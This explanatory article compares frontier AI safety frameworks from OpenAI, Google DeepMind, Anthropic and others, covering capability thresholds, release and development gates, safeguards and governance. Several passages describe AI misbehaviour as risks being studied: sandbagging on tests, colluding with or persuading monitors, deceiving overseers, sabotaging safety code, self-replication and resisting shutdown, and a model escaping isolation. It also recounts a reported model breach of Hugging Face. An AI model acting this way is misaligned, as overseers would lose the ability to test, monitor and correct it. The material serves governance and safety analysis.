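# Tracked and critical capability categories in frontier AI safety frameworks

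## What does it mean for a capability to block a release?

A frontier safety framework is a set of rules that an AI developer publishes for finding and handling severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Because the bar for severity is high, the frameworks cover a short list of dangerous capabilities, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A developer's other policies cover everyday failings such as false or offensive answers.

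A capability blocks a release when the framework forbids the developer from deploying a model that has it until the protections against the danger are good enough. For some capabilities on its list, the developer only has to run tests and publish the results.

### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first "responsible scaling policy" on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable promise was to pause scaling or delay new models whenever their capabilities exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A week later, METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted each developer to state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections,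 and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling. METR also allowed that, in some scenarios, a developer might continue if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). At the summit, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models came to them. It also promised to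 continue development and deployment only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

Four more companies joined later. The December 2025 edition of METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers twelve published frameworks. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, still had no framework listed in METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

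### From threat model to decision

The frameworks differ in wording, but the larger ones follow much the same steps. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to severe harm. It specifies who would act, what that person lacks today, and what the AI would supply. In METR's biological example, the person lacks expertise. Someone with enough training could probably already build a dangerous weapon, and a model that walks people through laboratory protocols would enable more people to do so.

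The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model. This is a level of ability at which the framework requires some action. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its main thresholds by tracing the foreseeable paths to severe harm, then identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. A model reaches OpenAI's lower biological threshold if it gives "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI judges whether the help is meaningful by comparing it with what such people could do using the tools available in 2021.

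Developers then run evaluations to test whether a model is near the threshold. A model that refuses dangerous questions can still have the dangerous knowledge, so OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse on safety grounds and gives them its best supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since users may later find better ways to elicit it. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that are meant to be triggered before a model reaches the critical capability level.

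Someone has to judge formally whether the model has reached the threshold, because test scores alone are not enough to decide this. That judgement depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy put the burden on the company, which would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless staff could show that the model was sufficiently far below it (Anthropic, 2024).

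A model over the threshold needs safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk and which many frameworks call mitigations. The last step is a decision about residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At its higher thresholds, Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given use of the model is acceptably safe.

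### Why the threshold measures ability

Developers base these thresholds on what a model can do, not on harm someone has already done with it. A record of past harm only helps with dangers that have already appeared, and OpenAI's criteria together select for those that haven't. To qualify for its strictest treatment, a harm must be one that nobody could cause in the same way with existing tools, and it must either happen immediately or have no feasible remedy. The first observed case of such a harm would be the catastrophe itself. OpenAI accepts in a footnote that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Capability thresholds are also more practical because developers can test a model's abilities before release, while evidence of misuse by customers arrives only afterwards.

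Blocking releases based on capability leads to false alarms. A model may cross a threshold and never hurt anyone, because the people who would misuse it lack money, materials or a laboratory. In 2023, METR worried about evaluations that constantly raise the alarm, and thought the science was too new to promise tests that would avoid this and still catch the real warning signs.

A model's capability starts the process that can block a release. The developer considers the likelihood of actual harm later, when it weighs residual risk. Google DeepMind, for example, considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were. It also considers whether other public models offer the same capability with few protections, in which case its own release would add little risk. This comparison is reasonable, but it means that one company's careless release can make the next company's release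 easier to approve.

### Behaviour, weights, and who is using the model

People can get at a dangerous ability in two ways, which call for different safeguards. They can ask the model for help through the product. To prevent this, a developer can train the model to refuse, run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), monitor accounts, or limit access to people it has vetted. They can also steal the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. A thief can then run the model on private machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and can retrain it to stop refusing. METR points out that the protections on a deployed model work only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. Security therefore matters from the moment a capable model exists, even if the developer never sells access to it.

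"Deployment" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean external use by customers or the public, or internal use by the developer's own staff and systems, for example as a programming agent with access to company servers. The main worry with external deployment is misuse by strangers, while with internal deployment it is more often that a model will act against its instructions while it has privileged access.

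Only some gates cover internal use. Anthropic's 2024 standards for deployment applied to employees as well as customers. Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that covered only external release would not have applied to that model. OpenAI now separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

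### Four consequences

Frameworks attach four broad kinds of consequence to a capability.

| Consequence | What the developer has to do | What stops in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Study and report | Test for the capability and disclose results | Nothing |
| Proportionate review | Judge the residual risk, with effort scaled to a lesser harm | Release, while the review lasts |
| Deployment gate | Establish that safeguards are sufficient for the planned use | Release, and internal use if the rule covers it |
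| Development gate | Establish that safeguards are sufficient for development itself | Further training or development, whatever the release plans |

Linden, a hypothetical model, has just finished training. In tests, it can coach someone with an undergraduate science degree through producing a known pathogen, and it catches the mistakes that would normally make that person fail.

If biology is a report-only category, Linden's developer describes the finding in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report test results and safeguards. It releases Linden on schedule, with the ability intact. Outsiders at least learn of the ability and can object or prepare. Anthropic treated cyberattack skills in much the same way in 2024. It promised tests and documentation but set no threshold or safeguards, partly because the same skills might help defenders.

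Under a proportionate review, staff have to look at what could go wrong and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They might add a filter on laboratory questions and approve Linden within weeks. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels, which it introduced in April 2026 for significant harms short of its main thresholds, work roughly this way. The reviewers can refuse, so a review can also hold up a release, but the developer doesn't have to meet a heavier burden of proof, such as producing a full safety case.

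A deployment gate bars a developer from releasing a model to customers until the developer has shown that its safeguards are sufficient. That could mean refusals and classifiers that withstand determined attempts to bypass them, plus security that prevents a criminal group from stealing the weights. The developer can continue training the model in the meantime, and its staff can use the model if the gate covers only external deployment. In METR's stricter original example, a developer that could not stop users, including its own employees, from getting help with bioweapons would also have to refrain from internal deployment. A developer can satisfy the gate without removing the model's dangerous knowledge. For example, it might block dangerous biology for the public but allow vetted laboratories to access it.

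A development gate stops the training. Of the four gates, it sets back a company in a race the most, and the argument for it is that some dangers arise before release. METR gives two examples. Further training makes the weights more dangerous to lose while security is still inadequate, and some faults, such as a model only pretending to share its developer's aims, can be found and fixed only during training. In the 2023 example, a developer unable to protect Linden's weights would secure them as well as it could and build no further models with such skills until its security caught up. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if it cannot reach the necessary deployment safeguards, and pauses further development of capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary security.

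In its 2025 survey of twelve frameworks, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Only six had both. The count of eight is generous because it includes Nvidia for a passage about mechanisms to pause development "when necessary", which names no threshold. The survey also predates the new version of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026 according to METR's *Published company policies*.

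### The same word at different companies

Company labels do not match these four consequences. At OpenAI, a Tracked Category is an area of capability, such as cybersecurity, in which a model that reaches the "High" threshold may not be released without sufficient safeguards. Google DeepMind uses "tracked" for the lower of its two levels, below the Critical Capability Levels. Microsoft calls any capability it assesses models for "tracked", and then rates each model's risk from low to critical.

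The consequences of reaching a "critical" level differ between companies. Reaching it can halt development at OpenAI, and does so at Meta if the company cannot mitigate the risk. Amazon's Critical Capability Thresholds can block deployment, but METR found no condition there for halting development. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's critical levels for misuse, development may continue as long as the weights are secure enough. Meta also assigns "Do not release" to its "high" level, one step below critical. Comparing frameworks therefore requires checking what each company says must stop at a given level and what would let it resume.

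## How does OpenAI decide which capabilities block a release?

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and April 2025. The later version changed which dangers get a formal threshold and the test for whether safeguards are good enough.

### The 2023 rules: a score after mitigation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four "tracked risk categories": cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN). It rated the risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. A model posed a medium cybersecurity risk if it roughly doubled an attacker's productivity on key tasks, and a high risk if it could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI called these levels speculative and expected to refine them. "We really need to have science,"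 Aleksander Madry, then the company's head of preparedness, told Axios in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

Staff scored each model twice in every category. For the pre-mitigation score, they tested versions without protections, including versions that they had trained further for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation score, they ran the same tests on the model with its protections in place. Three rules depended on these scores:

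- If a model reached high before mitigation, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to harden its security against theft of the weights.
- OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after mitigation.
- OpenAI could develop a model further only if it scored high or below after mitigation, although work that made the model safer could continue.

A forecast alone could lead OpenAI to stop training a model. In OpenAI's example, staff discover a better prompting technique and now expect a model to reach critical risk in cybersecurity by the time its training ends in six months. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has mitigations that will keep the remaining risk at high or below. The limits on deployment and development were still in force in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) described them in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit.

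The post-mitigation score was a poor measure of safety. Refusals lower a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, but a user may still extract the knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the refusals. The score also misses protections outside the model, such as account monitoring and bans. In version 2, OpenAI called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and said it would assess each safeguard directly.

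Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safeguards don't change a model's capability level. OpenAI separately assesses whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. High capabilities significantly increase existing routes to such harm, while Critical capabilities open a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because, it said, they had played no operational part in its work. That reason is odd, since medium had been the highest level at which a model could be deployed.

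The change fixed the measurement problem but removed the written description of what a releasable model could still do after mitigation. In 2023, a releasable model in the CBRN category, for example, could help existing experts create a known threat but could not enable someone with only basic training to do so. The new standard, "sufficiently minimize," has no comparable description.

### Five criteria for tracking a capability

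The 2023 version had the same economic threshold as version 2's definition of severe harm, hundreds of billions of dollars, but referred only to "many individuals" harmed or killed, where version 2 requires thousands. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, uses a much lower threshold and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

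A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** A plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale described above.
- **Net new.** Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at that scale, for that cost or with that kind of perpetrator.
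- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its criteria. Four of them describe the danger itself, while measurability depends on whether people know how to test for the capability. A capability could therefore be as deadly as any that OpenAI tracks and still go untracked because nobody yet has a way to test for it.

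Biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the criteria in 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological capability to a new list of Research Categories, which it studies without setting thresholds.

The nuclear decision is a useful test of the criteria. The harm from a nuclear weapon would be severe and immediate. The risk of a small group building one with AI help would also be net new, since only states have built them so far. Plausibility is less certain. OpenAI points out that a builder needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model cannot supply. The information needed to make a working weapon is also extensive and classified.

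Nuclear capability most clearly fails the measurability criterion. Testers need to know which advice is correct to judge whether a model's advice would help build a bomb, and OpenAI says that nuclear weapons development can't be fully studied outside a classified setting. The company doesn't say which criterion nuclear capability fails, but its explanation is mostly about this problem and the physical barriers. The 2023 framework hinted at the argument about physical barriers. It called for drastic action against CBRN help for people with basic training, "especially" in biology and chemistry, because their material requirements are less onerous.

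OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons and tests whether they do. If it found that a model could meaningfully help with a nuclear threat, its listed response is to heighten safeguards and consider further action in consultation with the US government. The move therefore removed an automatic check on releases but left everyday protections in place. The later *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same gap, since it includes nuclear attacks among its risks but describes only biological and chemical threats in the upper tiers of its CBRN scale.

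### High and Critical in each category

In the biology and chemistry category, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, as the hypothetical model Linden would. OpenAI worries that terrorism with familiar agents could become more frequent at this level. It tests mainly for biological capability, because biological threats can be more severe, and uses the results to judge the whole category.

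A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to an agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class. OpenAI says that a new agent of that class could kill millions, with few defences available. A model also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

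These definitions are narrower than those of 2023. In the older version, a model also reached Critical if it enabled anyone, even without training, to create a known threat. A model reached High if it helped an expert develop any new threat, because OpenAI considered even a weak new threat an early sign of more serious ones. Version 2 drops both provisions. Helping complete beginners create known threats now appears to fall under High, so it no longer restricts development in the same way.

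In **cybersecurity**, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI fears that this would upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against such targets given only a general goal. The 2023 wording required the first ability "across all software projects", which almost no system could satisfy, so version 2 made this threshold easier to reach. In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

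The **AI self-improvement** category covers a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research into its own successors. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research and gives two signs of it. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a lasting speedup, in which OpenAI makes a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks). At that speed, OpenAI's oversight might no longer catch new risks as they appeared, including the risk of losing control of the system.

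The lagging indicator would give a late warning, because the acceleration has to last several months before it counts. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI could train three or more generations of models in that time. The leading indicator would come sooner, but OpenAI doesn't specify how far an agent must surpass human scientists, or at which tasks.

### What OpenAI requires at High

The required safeguards differ by category:

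| High capability in | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Before external deployment | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None listed | None listed |

The security controls apply while OpenAI develops the model, whether or not it plans a release. The misuse safeguards for biology apply only to external deployment, so OpenAI's staff could use Linden before those safeguards were ready.

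Cybersecurity is the only category for which version 2 lists safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It lists them there because a model skilled at hacking could attack OpenAI itself. If the model can also act on its own for long periods, it might get around the isolated environments and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other danger. OpenAI mentions this autonomy when it describes the risk but not when it lists the safeguards, so it is unclear whether a High cyber model without such autonomy needs misalignment safeguards. This later became a point of dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also leaves "large-scale" undefined.

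For High capability in self-improvement, the table requires only security controls. OpenAI treats High in this category as a milestone on the way to Critical, and wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. Requiring only security makes some sense for external releases, since the main danger comes from what a model does inside an AI company. But the same reasoning suggests that OpenAI should require safeguards for internal use, and the table lists none. Elsewhere, version 2 has a stricter general rule that every High model must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risk before deployment. OpenAI doesn't explain what this rule adds to the security controls for a model that is High only in self-improvement.

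### How OpenAI judges whether safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI first lists the plausible ways a planned deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one, staff choose safeguards, decide how to measure their effectiveness, and set the minimum level required.

For each way malicious users could cause harm, OpenAI can rely on one or more of three claims. The first is that users can't get the dangerous help because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. Evidence might come from experts who try to break the protections, or from public rewards for successful jailbreaks. The second is that monitoring will stop misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, which testers could check by counting how many accounts they can create without detection. The third is that the people with access won't misuse the model, which OpenAI could support with, for example, identity checks and existing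 customer relationships.

For a misaligned model, OpenAI lists five possible claims:

- The model can't carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- It consistently applies human values, even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
- Human and AI oversight detects and stops harmful actions.
- The system gives the model no means to cause the harm, for example because it has no internet access or credentials.

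Some of these claims are easier to support than others. Engineers can test restrictions on internet access by trying to bypass them. To test an oversight system, they can deliberately train a hostile agent and see whether the monitors catch it. The evidence for good values is weaker. OpenAI suggests red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a clean record in past deployments, but a model with well-hidden aims could pass both.

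The security requirements for High models include encryption, strict limits on access to the weights, round-the-clock incident response and independent audits. OpenAI does not state which attackers these controls must withstand, which makes the requirement hard for outsiders to check, because controls that stop an ordinary criminal group may fail against a foreign intelligence service.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, raised a similar objection to the safeguards as a whole. It called the new structure more sensible than the old one and welcomed its attention to misalignment during internal deployment, but argued that the framework was not much of a commitment because OpenAI had generally not specified a level of assurance for its safeguards. The criticism is fair, because version 2 requires staff to set a target for each safeguard but sets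 no minimum, and OpenAI can choose a different target for each release.

### What happens at Critical

In all three categories, reaching the Critical level requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed in April 2025, and all of the example safeguards in version 2 are for High models. OpenAI said that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

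Taken literally, the halt could end when OpenAI writes down a standard. The general rule is stricter because it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whatever the release plans. Both conditions matter because staff need the standard to know which safeguards to build, and the model remains dangerous until those safeguards are in place.

OpenAI also calls for additional safeguards when it forecasts that a model will reach Critical, so staff don't have to wait until a finished model does. Version 2 omits the 2023 exception for development that makes a model safer. This could cause a problem if the best way to fix a dangerous model were to train it further, for example to make it refuse more reliably.

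### How a Research Category can tighten a gate

The five Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. It also lists a "potential response" for each, and several of these would affect whether a model can go out:

| Research Category | What the model could do | OpenAI's potential response |
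|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety tests than in real use | Find a way to test its full ability, or assume a cautious upper bound |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, causing severe harm through illegal activity | Make this a Tracked Category |
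| Undermining safeguards | Deceive overseers, collude with monitoring models or sabotage safety code | Require the case for its safeguards to hold up despite this ability, if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Meaningfully help create a radiological threat, or help develop or obtain a nuclear one undetected | Heighten safeguards and consult the US government |

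Suppose Linden scored just below High in biology, and researchers then discovered that it gave worse answers whenever it recognised a test. OpenAI could no longer rely on that score. If its testers couldn't overcome the sandbagging, they would estimate the most that Linden might be able to do. That estimate could put Linden at High, and OpenAI would then have to provide misuse safeguards before external release, even though sandbagging has no release requirement of its own.

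A finding that a model can undermine safeguards affects whether OpenAI can rely on them to justify a release. Suppose OpenAI planned to have a second AI model monitor Linden, but researchers found that Linden could persuade the monitor to ignore Linden's actions. Linden's biological capability would be unchanged, but the monitor would no longer be good evidence that a release was safe. OpenAI would need a safeguard that worked even if the two models colluded, such as blocking Linden's access to the relevant tools.

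The requirements for self-improvement list only security, but a model that was High only in that category would also need a report on misalignment safeguards if it had a high degree of long-range autonomy. The report would show whether the safeguards were adequate, but OpenAI has not yet decided which deployments should depend on that finding.

Autonomous replication was downgraded more than any other capability when OpenAI revised its 2023 framework. Under that framework, a model was at critical risk in the autonomy category if it could survive and copy itself with minimal instruction, or steal its own weights despite OpenAI's security. OpenAI would have had to reduce that risk before developing the model's capabilities further. The company now considers the threat models for replication too immature for tracking. If a model gains this ability, OpenAI plans to make replication a Tracked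 Category, but it does not commit to pausing the model's release or development while it writes the new thresholds.

### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

The Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, reviews two documents. The Capabilities Report presents test results that help the group judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend deployment, request more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

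The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. This person can accept the remaining risk and approve a release against the group's advice, or act without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, and members serve renewable one-year terms.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These powers are the framework's only formal check on the chief executive, and how well they work depends on what the board learns in time to act. Under the 2023 rules, the board received documentation without having to ask, and OpenAI's leadership had to consult it on appointments to the advisory group. Version 2 is less explicit and offers the committee "visibility into processes".

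OpenAI's written commitment to outside checks also became weaker. In 2023, OpenAI said qualified third parties would audit its evaluations. Under version 2, it works with outside evaluators when it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. Any employee can still report a suspected violation or request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation.

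The 2023 framework assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to run evaluations and send monthly reports to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. OpenAI disbanded the team in late July 2026 and divided its work on biological and cyber risks among other teams, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The framework stayed in place, and the teams that took over may do the work equally well, but OpenAI no longer has a separate unit for the most severe risks.

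### The marginal risk clause

OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, under three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
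- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause rests on the same reasoning as Google DeepMind's comparison with other public models. If a rival had already published the weights of a model as capable as Linden, strict limits on Linden would mostly inconvenience legitimate researchers.

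The clause protects less against a race to the bottom than it appears to. OpenAI only needs stronger safeguards than the careless developer, so if that developer has none, almost any protection is enough. The requirement not to increase overall risk is much stronger, but OpenAI itself judges whether it meets this requirement, and the judgement is difficult. A second source of dangerous help can add risk because it may be easier to use, more reliable or available to more people than the first.

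The clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge the change publicly, which at least lets outsiders see and challenge it. However, even when OpenAI does not use the clause, its advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient for a release. The clause does not require OpenAI to acknowledge that judgement publicly.

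## What do Google DeepMind's tracked and critical levels each require?

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) concern severe harm, and its Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) concern significant but less extreme harm. When a model reaches either kind of level, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public. For a CCL, staff must also write a safety case, so the release requirements for a TCL are lighter.

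### From version 1 to version 3.1

Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024, with seven CCLs in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. It aimed to test its models each time their effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If a model's test results triggered a warning before the right protections were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. It had drawn up scales of security and deployment measures but had not yet decided which measures each CCL needed.

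Google DeepMind (2025) filled part of that gap in version 2, published on 4 February 2025. The company recommended a security level for each misuse CCL and required an approved safety case before general release. It dropped the CCLs for helping experts develop new biological threats and for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves. Two months later, OpenAI also left the latter ability without a threshold. Google DeepMind also weakened its promise to pause, saying only that a response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold.

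Version 3 followed on 22 September 2025 and added a CCL for harmful manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company was also extending safety cases to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research skills. Google DeepMind removed the sentence about putting work on hold and instead listed conditions under which it would accept a model's risk. It introduced these conditions with "if, for example", so it could also accept the risk on other grounds.

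Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, is the newest on Google DeepMind's list of versions. In it, the company deleted "for example" and added the TCLs, which Flynn and colleagues described as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still assessed the company's latest model against both kinds of level.

### From a path to harm to a threshold

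Each critical capability level (CCL) is the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to follow a path to severe harm.

For example, the first version of the framework included a biological threshold for amateurs. Google DeepMind observed that many dangerous biological agents are out of reach of non-experts, who don't know which agents could do great harm or how to obtain and use them. A model could provide that knowledge by suggesting plausible attacks or giving detailed instructions. It would not need to operate laboratory equipment or act on its own, so the threshold included neither ability.

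The word "minimal" matters because Google DeepMind also considers a model's risk acceptable if it has reached none of the thresholds, on the grounds that such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to the harm. That inference depends on how complete the list of paths is, since a model could be dangerous in a way that nobody foresaw and still pass. The company says it continues to look for other areas of severe risk.

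The definitions have also moved from abilities towards outcomes. Under version 2, a model reached one of the cyber thresholds if it reduced the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. Since version 3, it has had to help attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The newer definition is closer to what the company worries about, because cheaper attacks might do little damage if defenders also improve, but it is harder to test. An experiment can measure how much time or money a model saves an attacker, but the expected harm also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how well their targets respond.

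Version 3.1 has five CCLs:

| CCL | What the model can do, or has done | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Help people with low to medium resources in "reference scenarios", adding expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
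| Machine learning R&D acceleration 1 | Has sped up AI development, so that progress is substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
| Machine learning R&D automation 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |

The acceleration threshold has changed the most. In version 1, it covered a model that *could* greatly speed up research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2, it covered a model that could speed up AI development or already had, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Since version 3, it has covered only a model that has already sped up development, and the company gives no figure. Like OpenAI's lagging indicator, the threshold is therefore met only after the speedup has happened, although the company can set its early warnings at a lower level.

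Google DeepMind can use both tests and records of its own research progress to judge the two research thresholds. It points out that tests for misuse need a margin of caution because criminals may work harder than its own testers to get weapons advice out of a model. But it doesn't expect any outside group to put much more effort into AI research than Google does.

### What the security levels protect against

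The security levels follow a framework by RAND, an American research institute, for protecting model weights. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals and principles for each level but doesn't commit to the specific measures RAND lists.

Google DeepMind created Level 2+ by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's second level. The measures may include background checks, a dedicated insider-threat team, reviews of training data for tampering, and round-the-clock incident response. At Level 3, the company may add controls that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone. At Level 4, it may isolate the weights further and strengthen the security of its data centres.

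The company raised the three misuse CCLs from Level 2 to Level 2+ in version 3.1 but left its reasons for each recommendation unchanged. For CBRN, it argues that a leak could be very damaging because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. It also argues that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal its weights. The second argument is weaker, since a skilled thief could steal the weights and pass them on.

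For cyber, Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but recommends a security level aimed at non-state attackers. It thinks automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage if the model were stolen, and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. For manipulation, it expects harm to develop more slowly and society to have some defences.

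Models that speed up AI research get more protection because a thief could use them to build still more capable models. Google DeepMind recommends only Level 3 protection for acceleration because it expects the gains to come from whole systems of models and workflows, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief. It recommends Level 4 for full automation, which could let someone with enough computing power reach much greater capabilities in a short time. The company stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt Level 4.

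These levels are recommendations, and the company can approve a model whose security falls short of them. It can judge the security adequate because it matches the protection that other developers give to similar models, or decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The company could therefore publicly release the weights of a model over a CCL without breaching the framework's security rule, though for a misuse CCL it would still have to find the remaining risk of the release acceptable.

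### The two tracked levels

A model reaches the tracked level for CBRN uplift if the help it gives people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. The critical level covers the same people and reference scenarios and differs only in the scale of the harm.

The difference between significant and severe harm is hard to apply from the outside. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for not explaining what separates significant from severe. OpenAI at least gives rough figures for severe harm, in deaths and dollars. Without any figures, two careful reviewers could classify a model differently based on the same test results.

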